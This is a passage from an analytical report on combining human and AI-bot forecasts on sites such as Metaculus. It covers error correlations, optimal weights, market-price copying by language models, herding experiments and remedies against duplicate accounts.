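| 83% (one vote each) | 0.566 |
| 100% | 0.802 |

Giving every forecaster equal weight more than doubles the error variance compared with the best split between bots and people. It also does much worse than ignoring the bots, even though each bot is exactly as accurate as each person. Giving the bots any share of the total weight up to 59% beats using the people alone. An equal split between the two groups has about 20% more error variance than the best split, so it is a fairly safe choice for site operators who know little about the correlations.

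### If bots are more accurate, or share people's errors

The 29% assumes that bots and people are equally accurate and that bots' errors are unrelated to people's, and both assumptions may well be wrong. The next table varies both for the same 100 bots and 20 people. The last three columns give the bots' best share of the weight at different correlations between a bot's errors and a person's.

| Each bot's error variance, compared with a person's | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 |
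|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as large | 22% | 9% | 0% |
| The same | 29% | 18% | 7% |
| Half as large | 46% | 43% | 39% |

If bots and people are equally accurate, the bots' best weight falls to zero when their errors have a correlation of 0.335 with people's, which is barely higher than the correlation between people's own errors. At that point the bots repeat people's mistakes and add larger ones of their own. More accurate bots keep most of their weight even when they share errors with people, because they contribute accuracy as well as different mistakes.

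These correlations are hard to measure because chance affects every forecaster's errors at once. Suppose that each event in a long series has a true probability of 70%, and that two forecasters each miss this figure by about 10 points, in unrelated ways. If their errors are measured against the outcomes, recorded as 1 or 0, they will still correlate at about 0.95, because both forecasts are far too high whenever an event fails to happen. No forecaster could have avoided these shared errors, which come almost entirely from chance. A high correlation between errors measured against outcomes is therefore weak evidence that forecasters think alike.

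Chance adds the same amount to the error variance of every forecaster and every weighted average, so it doesn't change which weights are best. A site can find a good split from past scores without estimating r.

### Evidence that language models share errors

The best bots tend to use similar models. Nine makers of top-ten bots answered Metaculus's survey about the spring 2026 season, according to *What AI forecasting strategy works best*. All of their bots used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for the final forecast, and nearly all used GPT-5.4.

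Bots that use the same model may still make different errors, because their makers wrote different research tools and a bot can average GPT-5.4 with models from other companies. But if GPT-5.4 tends to underestimate how long court cases take, nearly all of the best bots can make that mistake on the same day.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money each would raise, while fundraising was still under way. Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models produced very similar rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between them.

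Those are correlations between forecasts, which agree partly because they are partly right. The rankings from these models each correlated at about 0.7 with the actual results, so two rankings with unrelated errors would correlate with each other at about 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Removing the agreement that comes from being right leaves an error correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The illustrative 0.8 falls within that range, but this estimate rests on only 30 projects and still includes shared luck, since some projects surprised everybody.

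The smallest model, GPT-5-Nano, correlated at only 0.44 to 0.65 with the other models in its family and was much less accurate. Human experts also agreed less with the models, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 for the top ones, and they agreed about as little with each other.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two related 2026 papers. Aitchison and colleagues found that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated, and that a somewhat weaker model with more distinctive forecasts can improve a combination considerably. Jeddi and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more with combined human forecasts. This could mean that bots increasingly share people's errors as they improve, which would lower the weight they should get. But two perfect forecasters would also agree with each other, so a correlation between bots' and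 people's forecasts isn't enough to show that they share errors.

Some causes of shared error are easy to identify. Models from one company often have the same training cutoff. Douven (2026) tested 15 models in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, including three OpenAI models that all had a cutoff of September 2024. Without web search, all three would lack the same news when asked about an event a year later. Search reduces this problem, but bots that use the same news service can still miss the same article. Bots that can see a market price may also copy it, along with the traders' errors.

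### Why large bot teams do worse

Even without weak members, a bot team soon gains little from adding more bots. If the members are equally accurate, averaging n of them captures (n − 1)/n of the possible reduction in error variance, whatever their error correlation. Two members capture half of it, five capture 80% and ten capture 90%. The correlation determines how large the possible reduction is. Averaging an unlimited number of forecasters would remove 70% of one forecaster's error variance at a correlation of 0.3, but only 20% at 0.8.

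Repeated runs of one bot follow this pattern. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that researches each question ten times and combines the results. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the plain average of ten runs scored 0.1140. If ten runs capture 90% of the possible gain, an unlimited number would reach about 0.1135. On another set of questions in the paper, accuracy improved sharply from one run to five and only modestly from five to fifteen.

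In spring 2026, Metaculus's teams of two to ten bots scored about the same, and larger teams did worse. This happened again in the summer. Wilson reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros that season, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If the Pro team gave 60% to what happened, those scores would mean that the top ten gave it about 60% and the full field about 53%.

Shared errors alone cannot explain why the larger teams did worse. In Clemen and Winkler's formula, every additional forecaster of equal accuracy raises the effective number of forecasters, though sometimes by very little. The larger teams did worse because Metaculus adds the best bots first, so a bigger team always has a lower average quality.

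A few broken bots can't be the main reason either, since they would hardly move the median that Metaculus uses for yes-or-no questions. The score of −12.08 suggests that the typical bot was much worse than the top ten.

But a weak bot harms an average much more when the bots share errors. Suppose an eleventh bot joins an average of ten equally accurate bots. It gets equal weight, and its errors correlate with theirs as much as theirs do with each other. How much less accurate than the others can it be before it makes the average worse?

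| Error correlation | Newcomer helps if its typical error is no more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% larger than the others' |
| 0.3 | 10% larger |
| 0.8 | 1% larger |

If the bots' errors are independent, adding a fairly inaccurate bot still improves the mean forecast because its errors partly cancel the others'. A new bot has to be almost as accurate as the existing ones to help when errors have a correlation of 0.8, because little of the error cancels. The limits are somewhat different for the median, but for the same reason, a site should be stricter about quality when its bots are alike.

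A cleaner experiment would separate the effect of weak members from the effect of shared errors. Metaculus could draw many random teams of 10, 30 and 100 bots from the same pool, so that average quality stayed the same as the teams grew. If the larger random teams did at least as well as the smaller ones, weak members would account for the whole decline. Comparing teams drawn from one model family with equally good teams drawn from several would show how much shared errors reduce accuracy.

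Eleven of Metaculus's own bots in spring 2026 ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. This was useful for comparing search services, but a combination with one vote per bot gave DeepSeek-R1 at least eleven votes.

Averaging can't remove an error that every bot makes in the same direction, but a correction sometimes can. Alur and colleagues found that their language models were too cautious, often giving about 60% when 85% would have been right. They extremized the average of ten runs, so that 70% became 81%. This improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than they got from averaging ten runs instead of one. The correction may not work for every bot, and bot makers who answered the spring survey disagreed about whether such corrections help.

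Asking another language model to settle the disagreements doesn't always help either. When Alur and colleagues gave a model all ten forecasts and asked for a final answer, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average. A model that identified what the ten runs disagreed about and searched for evidence on those points did better, scoring 0.1125, probably because it added information that the first ten runs had missed.

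### Fitted weights for language models

If bots share errors, a site might do better by using past questions to learn which models complement each other. Douven tested this on questions from Manifold, using the 15 models without web search. The fitted methods learned their weights from 160 questions that resolved before September 2025. Douven then scored all the methods on 94 later questions, which resolved after every model's training cutoff.

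| Method | Brier score on the 94 later questions |
|---|---|
| Fitted weights (logistic regression) | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Plain mean of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |

Both fitted methods beat every individual model and the plain mean. The fitted weights barely correlated with each model's accuracy (−0.075). They correlated more with how much a model's errors differed from the rest (0.482), as one would expect if the method used the models to correct each other. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

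This is only modest evidence that different errors produced the gain. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.482 narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p is about 0.07). A bigger problem is that the plain mean did much worse than always answering 50% (a row that is simple arithmetic, not one of Douven's methods). The models were therefore far too confident, and any method that pulled their forecasts towards 50% would have improved the score.

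Douven also found a formula that scored 0.243 using only the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku. Its output depends on the difference between the two forecasts and always lies between 27% and 73%. Avoiding extreme forecasts probably explains much of its success. Douven had also derived the formula from data that included about half of the 94 questions.

Peng and colleagues used many more questions. They took forecasts from ForecastBench and sorted the 70 models that made them into 16 overlapping groups, so that the models in each group had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They asked whether two weaker models could together match the best model in their group. To avoid pairing near-copies, they had chosen one model from each family. They treated GPT-5 with two different prompts as one family, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini as separate families.

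When Peng and colleagues fitted the weights, 28% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best model in their group, compared with 6% under a plain mean. With fitted weights, 96% of pairs matched or beat both their members, compared with 66% under a plain mean. Adding more models made little difference. At least one fitted pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, at least one trio did in 12, and at least one team of four or five did in 11.

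The figure of 11 groups out of 16 looks better than the 28% because a group counts as a success if any one of its pairs does well, and groups averaged about 70 pairs each. Peng and colleagues picked the winning pairs by their scores on the test questions, but a real site would have to choose its pair before seeing those scores.

The test was also easier than forecasting new events because Peng and colleagues split the questions at random, so the weights could learn from events that happened at the same time as the test events. The fitted weights did not have to add up to 100%, so the method could scale all forecasts up or down. A control experiment indicated that rescaling individual models' forecasts could not generally explain the gains. But the gains were most common on finance questions, where even the best models had Brier scores of 0.210 to 0.247, hardly better than always answering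 50%.

Both papers support choosing a few different models over collecting as many as possible. They provide weaker evidence for precise fitted weights, which might work less well with next year's questions and models.

### Tests that mixed people and bots

For Brier scores, a simple formula shows when mixing two forecasts helps. Let w be the bots' weight, and let D be the average squared difference between the bots' forecast and the people's. The mixture's Brier score is exactly

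w × (bots' score) + (1 − w) × (people's score) − w(1 − w) × D.

The last term is the benefit of disagreement. The best weight for the bots is

1/2 − (bots' score − people's score) / (2D),

limited to between 0 and 1. Two equally accurate forecasts should get half the weight each. If one is better, the other still deserves some weight as long as D is larger than the gap between their scores. The same formula gives 29% for the earlier example.

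Alur and colleagues averaged their system's forecasts with market prices. The prices mostly represent human judgment, although some traders may have used bots. Their larger test covered 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. Market prices had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system scored 0.126. A weighted average that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone.

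These scores imply that D was about 0.043, so the system and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. Because they differed that much, even the less accurate forecast was useful. The result comes from a backtest, and Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of the system's search results leaked later information, which may have slightly raised the system's weight.

Mixing the system's forecasts with market prices didn't help in the smaller test, on 76 ForecastBench questions. The system alone scored 0.075, better than the mixture at 0.079 and the market price at 0.097. With so few questions, the system's best weight was very uncertain, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The system seems to have seen the market prices already, since its score matches that of the version with access to them, while the version without access scored 0.085. If so, adding the price again could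 bring little new information.

Forecasters who can see a market price do not always use it well. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price available to them.

In the Kickstarter tournament, combining the best model's forecast with the best human investor's made it worse. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the projects in an order that correlated at 0.74 with the money they raised. The best of three human investors reached 0.45, and combining the two gave 0.67. Combining Gemini with a second strong model, GPT-5 Mini, gave 0.77, but that gain was not statistically significant.

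Csaszar and colleagues used standard voting and averaging rules that did not give the model extra weight for being more accurate. If the investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with Gemini's, the top of the reported range, the investor's best weight would have been only about 4%. An equal vote would have been far too much, and even the best weights would have left the result at about 0.74.

The tournament provides little evidence about combining bots with skilled forecasters. Its human forecasters were three investors and 346 managers recruited online, who worked from the same project descriptions as the models. The managers' combined ranking correlated at only 0.19 with the results, but their top five picks included most of the big successes. Those five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. If the goal were to find a few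 big winners, the managers might have deserved more weight than their overall correlation suggests.

In the late 2010s, IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which research teams combined human judgment with statistical models on geopolitical questions. One of the resulting systems, SAGE, forecast more accurately than a comparison group without machine forecasts. Its models extrapolated from past data, so they probably made quite different errors from people reading the news. A language model that reads the same news as people may make errors more like theirs, even if it is far more accurate than the older models.

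The spring 2026 contest between Pros and bots gives a rough idea of what mixing their forecasts could achieve now. The midpoint between the two teams' scores was 0.6 points behind the Pros. Given how much the gap between the teams varied from question to question, averaging their probabilities would have beaten that midpoint by at most 0.4 points. An equal mixture would therefore have finished between 0.2 and 0.6 points behind the Pros, a difference much smaller than the margin of error.

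The two teams usually assigned similar probabilities to the actual outcomes, so combining their forecasts could improve accuracy only a little. When a combined forecast is already good, adding bots may save people's time more than it improves accuracy. Bots are more useful where few people forecast, or where people often disagree with them and are sometimes wrong.

### Setting the weights in practice

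A site that wants to include bots in its combined forecast should first remove the weak ones, scoring them on different questions from those it will use to test the combined forecast. When the bots' errors are highly correlated, adding one that is slightly worse than the rest makes the combined forecast less accurate.

Metaculus should then group the remaining bots by their underlying model. It can usually do this using the code or descriptions that bot makers share with it. If a bot averages two models, Metaculus can split the bot's weight between the two groups.

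Sites can start by grouping bots by model name, then check the groups against the bots' forecasts. Peng and colleagues put GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini in separate families, but most of the GPT-5 models in the Kickstarter tournament produced nearly the same rankings regardless of size. Two bots of similar accuracy belong in one group if their forecasts are much closer to each other than to those of other bots, whatever models their owners report.

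The site takes the median or mean within each group, then caps each group's share of the bots' total weight. Suppose 70 bots run on model A, 20 on model B and 10 on model C, and the error correlation is 0.8 within a group and 0.5 between groups.

| Rule | Weights of A, B and C | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per bot | 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.51 |
| No group above 40% | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.64 |
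| One vote per group | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.66 |

The cap gives nearly the same result as equal votes. Both improve only modestly on one vote per bot because the three models share many errors. A stronger reason for the cap is that it protects against a fault in one model. If an update makes every forecast from bots on model A 30 points too high, the bots' combined forecast rises by 21 points with one vote per bot but by 12 with the cap.

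A cap gives too little weight to bots built on a model that is much better than the others. The site can raise the cap for a group that keeps outperforming, but it should ask for evidence from several seasons, since model A's popularity among bot makers doesn't show that it will be accurate on next season's questions.

Finally, the site has to split the weight between bots and people. It can calculate the best split from the two groups' Brier scores and the average squared difference between their forecasts. It should fit the weights on older questions and test them on later ones, as Douven did with the model weights. If it divides the questions at random instead, questions about the same election can end up in both halves, and the weights may look better than they would on new events.

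The test should compare the fitted weights with equal weights and with human forecasts alone. If the fitted weights don't beat those simple alternatives on later questions, the site has no good reason to use them. The site should also repeat the test when bots change models, since weights that suited last year's bots may be too low for this year's.

The estimated split will still be imprecise. In Alur and colleagues' test with 322 markets, the interval for the system's best weight ran from 12% to 47%. A contest with 99 shared questions would leave a margin of error of at least 30 percentage points either way. A site with so little data should start near an equal split and move only part of the way towards the fitted split.

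Small mistakes in the split add little to the Brier score. The increase is D times the square of the error in the weight. With the D of 0.043 from that test, being 10 points away from the best weight adds 0.0004. Being 50 points away, as a site might be if it weighted every forecaster equally, adds 0.011, more than twice what Alur and colleagues gained by mixing.

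## Copying, herding and duplicate accounts

Forecasts can also agree because forecasters see each other's forecasts. A bot that submits a number taken from a visible aggregate or market price is copying. A forecaster who moves toward the crowd and gives their own evidence too little weight is herding. Copying, herding and an owner submitting one forecast from many accounts all make an aggregate look better supported than it is.

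### Why copying pays on a forecasting site

The Community Prediction is hard to beat. Metaculus reported in 2025 that the Community Prediction had an average peer score of 12.9 and had ranked in the top ten of the site's global leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. A program that resubmitted it every hour would earn nearly the same score without reading any news, falling short only because it would have nothing to copy at the start of each question.

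Track-record weighting would then reward copying. Under the earlier shrinkage formula, a bot that averaged 12.9 points over 100 questions by copying would have an estimated skill of 9.5 points, about twice the estimate for a person who averaged 10 points over 30 questions through their own research. Contribution weights avoid this because removing a copy leaves the average unchanged.

Copies also slow an aggregate's response to news. If ten people are at 60% and one moves to 90% after learning something, the mean rises to 63%. If ten bots have also copied the old 60%, the same move raises the mean of all twenty forecasts to only 61.5%, and it stays there if the bots never update. If the bots keep copying the mean, it rises to 62.25% after the first round, and each further round closes half of the remaining gap to 63%.

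Copying can distort a median more. If all ten people move from 60% to 90% and the ten bots stay at 60%, the median is 75%. With recency weighting, the copies can stop the aggregate from moving. In the earlier example with 80 people and 20 bots, bots that copy the aggregate every morning hold 69% of the weight after each run, so the weighted median is the number they have just copied. It stays there until enough people update between runs.

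### Markets stop copying but can spread errors

In the Kelly model, a trader whose forecast equals the price stakes nothing, so a bot that copies the price has no influence on it. If the bot trades anyway, it loses, on average, what it pays in fees.

This protection works only within one market. Suppose a wealthy trader has mistakenly pushed a Polymarket contract to 70%. A bot that treats this price as evidence might buy Yes on Kalshi at 55 cents, and another might raise its Metaculus forecast from 50% to 60%. Someone who checks all three sites will then see more agreement than the evidence supports. When Polymarket's price is right, the same behavior helps by spreading good information to the other sites faster.

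In a Financial Times test of forecasts of Federal Reserve rate decisions, an AI system relied on market prices. It wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 meeting, and it listed Polymarket among its starting points before the September 2025 meeting. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, reports that the system did about as well as the market on these decisions and that superforecasters beat the market. Averaging such a system's forecast with the market price would add little, however accurate the system was.

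### What models do when they see the crowd's forecast

Some models copy market prices almost exactly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. At the time, it had the top score of any AI on market questions, ahead of several newer models. The prices were typically about ten days old, so GPT-4.5 could have done better by copying current ones.

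ForecastBench also runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Across 2,916 matched pairs, *The Copier Line* found that seeing the price raised the typical run's score by about 16 points on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made their forecasts less accurate than the price.

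*The Copier Line* also counted how often leading entries' forecasts fell within half a percentage point of the market price. The highest share for any entry was 67%. This does not prove that those entries copied the market, because about half of the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Two forecasters who independently consider an event nearly impossible will often both say 1%.

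Withholding the market price from bots also deprives them of useful information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the price as the most powerful single input for ForecastBench's market questions. A prompt can encourage a model to do more than repeat the price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether companies would mention certain words in earnings calls. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, and combining the resulting forecast with the price improved accuracy further. Transcripts of earlier calls are unusually good evidence about the next one, so the method may work less well for elections or legislation.

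### Whether the top systems could see prices

The AI systems that ranked level with superforecasters on ForecastBench had access to market prices. They competed on its tournament leaderboard, where the question set includes a price for every market question and the Forecasting Research Institute lets entrants add tools and other context. Entrants don't publish their prompts, so nobody outside the companies knows how much the systems used the prices.

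The superforecasters also had the market prices. *The Copier Line* quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison was therefore fair in this respect, but it did not test how well either side forecasts without a market price to start from.

Simple copying can't explain the score of Cassi's system on market questions. The system finished 5.7 index points above the score for submitting the price it was shown, while the superforecasters finished 4.7 above. It also beat the more recent price from the day forecasts were due (p = 0.004). *The Copier Line* argues that this p-value needs no correction for the 527 forecasters tested, because the institute had already singled out Cassi's system. But the institute did so because the system scored well on largely the same questions, so luck may still account for some of the lead. Cassi's system probably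 improves on market prices, but its accuracy without them is unknown.

A model could still have access to human forecasts if the price were removed from its prompt. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that models can find these forecasts through search or in their training data. On Manifold, for instance, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. If a model has read those forecasts, a finding that it matches the human crowd may be circular.

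Metaculus's contests between bots and Pros are better protected against copying, because neither side can see the other's forecasts. When the series began, Metaculus also favored questions that people could not find elsewhere, though a bot could still have found a prediction market on a similar event.

### Tuning a bot to match the crowd

Bot makers can also build copying into a bot's design without showing the bot the crowd's forecast. Wilson, who works for Metaculus, used software to search for better prompts, scoring each by how closely its forecasts matched the Community Prediction. This gives feedback within hours, while real outcomes take months. On 230 test questions, the two best prompts beat the ordinary one with GPT-4.1, the model they were tuned for, and with two other OpenAI models. They did worse with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

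The advantage did not last in live forecasting. Metaculus entered the tuned GPT-4.1 prompt in its fall 2025 tournament, where it averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, compared with 4.71 for the ordinary prompt. The difference is small enough that it could be luck. But a bot tuned this way also learns the crowd's mistakes, and some of the Community Predictions may have been out of date when Wilson used them as targets.

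Checking a bot against the crowd can be harmless. Panshul42, whose bot won the tournament in the second quarter of 2025, compared it with the Community Prediction on about 35 questions during development. But Panshul42 relied mostly on reading the bot's output and judging its reasoning, so the comparison served more to catch large errors than to make the bot match the crowd.

### How a cascade starts

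Even sensible forecasters can ignore their own evidence. The standard model of this, called an information cascade, comes from two 1992 economics papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In a simple version, forecasters answer Yes or No in turn. Each has one private piece of evidence that points to the correct answer 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier answers.

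| Forecaster | Own evidence | Earlier answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | None | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes, Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes, Yes, Yes | Yes |

The third forecaster has two pieces of evidence for Yes and one for No, so Yes is the sensible answer. The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have said Yes with either kind of evidence, and so learns nothing from that answer. This leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, as is everyone after them. Even if the next fifty people all had evidence for No, they would still say Yes.

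If forecasters follow their own evidence whenever the other evidence is evenly balanced, a long sequence ends in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time. A majority vote among 101 people who answered separately would be wrong less than one time in 10,000.

Asking for probabilities helps later forecasters work out what evidence each person had seen. After two Yes answers, a forecaster with evidence for No would give 70%, while one with evidence for Yes would give 93%. But later forecasters can't work this out if the site shows only a median, or if people move toward the crowd by different amounts.

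Partial herding also makes the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose ten people forecast in turn, and everyone after the first submits the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of the forecasts submitted so far. The first person's estimate gets 35% of the weight in the final average, and the tenth person's gets 5%. If their own estimates have equally large, independent errors, the final average is only as accurate as a simple average of 5.7 independent forecasts. Yet everyone after the first makes their own forecast more accurate by looking at the others. The tenth person's error variance, for example, is about 70% lower than if they had submitted their own estimate.

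### The Estimize experiment

Finance professionals, students and others predict companies' quarterly earnings on the site Estimize. For *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) worked with the site in 2015 to test whether hiding other people's forecasts helps. They hid the Estimize consensus and all individual estimates from randomly chosen users on randomly chosen stocks. They then matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by someone who could see everything.

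The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001. Treating each announcement as a coin flip gives about 0.02, which is weaker evidence in their favor. Forecasts from users who could see the page varied less, with a standard deviation about 11% lower, so fewer of their errors cancelled.

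In a pilot with 13 stocks, users made blind forecasts, then could revise them after seeing other users' forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Many of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the blind average missed by 7.44 cents a share and the revised average by 7.45. For Ford, the errors were 3.42 and 3.92 cents.

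Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. For the same 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time in the year after the switch. Other changes to the site could have contributed to the improvement. For stocks with more than 30 estimates, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant, so sites with large crowds may gain less from blind forecasting.

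The blind users could still see Wall Street's consensus, which gave them a reasonable starting point. A bot tournament could copy this arrangement by giving everyone the same base rates and news while hiding the other forecasts.

### Herding among language models

Language models sometimes herd much more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. In the new version, 168,480 agents running on 13 models each saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

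For each model, one group of 1,440 agents saw no information about the other agents. Eight separate groups of 720 saw a running count of recommendations, and another eight saw the counts with the most popular songs listed first. If popularity reflected only the songs' appeal, the groups would have had similar favorites.

When agents saw only the counts, their recommendations moved away from those of the uninformed group by about nine times as much, on average, as people's choices had in Music Lab. When they saw ranked lists, the shift was about four times as large as in Music Lab. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the ranked groups predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to uninformed agents did.

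People's choices also drifted back toward the better-liked songs in 15 of 16 Music Lab groups, but the models did not consistently correct themselves. More capable models herded less, and with ranked lists GPT-5 herded about as much as people did, but even the models that herded least did not reliably recover from a bad start.

These results may overstate the risk for forecasting, because the agents had no reward for being right and a song recommendation has no correct answer. The comparison with people is also inexact, since people listened to the songs and the models read lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues caution that attributing the difference to the models would require a matched experiment with people.

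Hansen and Lee (2025) found clearer evidence of the opposite in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave four language models a trading game that 32 finance professionals had played in an earlier study. Each player received a private signal about an asset's value and could see earlier players' decisions. The models traded on their private signal 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

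The models relied on their own signals more than would have maximized profit. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making optimal decisions, the models joined cascades in some cases where doing so was profitable, but they remained reluctant. Ignoring the crowd can cost an individual trader money while improving the group's combined information, as with the blind forecasters on Estimize.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model in the trading game had an explicit signal of known reliability, whereas a model choosing songs had little information besides titles and lyrics. A forecasting bot that has found a strong piece of news is more like the models in the trading game, and one that has found nothing useful is more like the models choosing songs. If so, bots will herd most on obscure questions, where the crowd is also likely to be small and easily misled.

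*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticizes herding experiments in which researchers simply tell a model that ten other agents chose an answer, because the agents never really interact. The song experiment avoids this problem, since its counts came from earlier agents' choices. The criticism also matters less for forecasting sites, where a bot's prompt usually gives the crowd forecast as a single number.

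### When people consult the same bots

People who all ask the same chatbot do not make independent forecasts, even if the crowd's forecast is hidden from them. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. But when forecasts are not independent, their aggregate can become less accurate even if each contributor improves.

In the earlier group of 20 people with an error correlation of 0.3, the average forecast has 0.335 times the error variance of one person. If a chatbot cut each person's error variance by a quarter but raised the correlation to 0.6, because they all read similar answers, the average would have 0.465 times one person's original error variance, 39% more than without the chatbot. In this example, the chatbot makes the average less accurate if it raises the correlation above about 0.42. These correlations are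 assumptions, and a site would have to measure its own.

Human forecasts also add less to automated ones when the people making them consult bots. If the people and the bots on a site get their numbers from the same model, giving each group half the weight no longer protects much against that model's mistakes.

Copying from chatbots may so far be a small problem among the best forecasters. Metaculus's Pros had access to AI tools in 2025, but those Metaculus asked said that teamwork and borrowing each other's methods had helped them more. Casual forecasters, who spend less time on each question, seem more likely to accept a chatbot's number unchanged.

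### What one owner can do with many accounts

One extreme forecast has little effect on a median, but the same forecast entered from several duplicate accounts can shift it substantially. Suppose nine people forecast 30%, 35%, 40% and so on up to 70%, which gives a median of 50%. If another person enters 90% from one account, the median rises to 52.5%, and if they enter it from five accounts, it rises to 62.5%.

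| Owner's accounts | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 55% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 60% | 62.3% |
| 8 | 70% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 71.1% |

A bot owner who has more accounts than there are human forecasters can set the median to any value. The extra accounts cost almost nothing, because the owner can run one bot and submit its answer from ten accounts.

An operator can also have a legitimate reason to run several accounts, as Metaculus does to compare language models. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus ran 42 of the 96 bots in its tournament and three of the ten bots on the team that faced the Pros. A site that treats such accounts as separate opinions counts the same prompt many times.

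Duplicate accounts can also collect extra rewards. On a question with 20 other forecasters, an owner who beats them and enters the same forecast from ten accounts would earn about 6.9 times as many total peer-score points as with one account. The total is less than ten times as high because each account is compared with an average that includes the other duplicates. Metaculus divides prizes in proportion to squared scores, so the ten accounts together would have about 4.8 times the claim on the prize pool. This is a good reason for its limit of one prize-eligible bot per user.

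An owner can also manufacture a good record by making different forecasts from different accounts. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, in 2023, assumes one candidate will win the next US presidential election and bases all forecasts about 2025 politics on that assumption. The forecaster has about a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of a terrible one. An owner with two accounts can back a different candidate with each, then abandon the account with the wrong guess. The remaining account has an excellent record that required no skill, and weighting by track record would give it a large influence on later combined forecasts.

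In the simple market model, a trader gains nothing by splitting money between accounts, because ten accounts with $10 each buy the same total number of contracts as one account with $100. This no longer holds if a play-money site gives every new account a starting balance, because each duplicate then adds new money. On a real exchange, extra accounts could help their owner get around limits on bet size per account.

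### Remedies and what they cost

The best-supported way to reduce copying and herding is a blind opening period, when forecasters can't see the crowd's forecast. In its 2024 bot series, Metaculus asked the bots its tournament questions before revealing the Community Prediction and counted only the forecasts in place when it was revealed. People typically had one to three days to forecast. The main drawback is that readers have no public forecast during the blind period, which matters in a fast-moving crisis. Individual forecasters also do slightly worse when they can't see the crowd's forecast, as they did on Estimize.

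After the blind period, a site can reveal the aggregate and let everyone revise. It should keep the blind forecasts and use them to measure skill, because a later forecast may be accurate only because the forecaster saw the aggregate. Readers would still get an updated number, but on questions that stay open for years, that number would depend mostly on forecasts made after the reveal. The site could hold another blind round every few months, although forecasters would remember the last published figure. Metaculus proposed giving a question half the normal weight the second time it appeared and a third the next time, because bots could by then copy the earlier forecasts.

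If a site scores forecasts from a snapshot taken at a hidden time, forecasters have to keep their forecasts up to date throughout, but a bot can still do this by copying the aggregate every hour. To make copying useless, the site has to take the snapshot before the aggregate becomes visible. Forecasters then earn nothing for updating later, so a site that also wants fresh forecasts needs to reward those separately.

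Identity checks make duplicate accounts harder to create, and counting only one bot per owner limits their influence on the aggregate. Both measures deter people who prefer to stay anonymous, and an owner can still recruit friends to register more bots. The one-bot limit would also exclude an owner's second bot even if it works differently. A site could instead let owners run as many bots as they like but average each owner's bots into one vote, which keeps the research value without the extra influence. These measures don't help when fifty honest owners each run the same free template, so the site still has to group bots by how similar their forecasts are.

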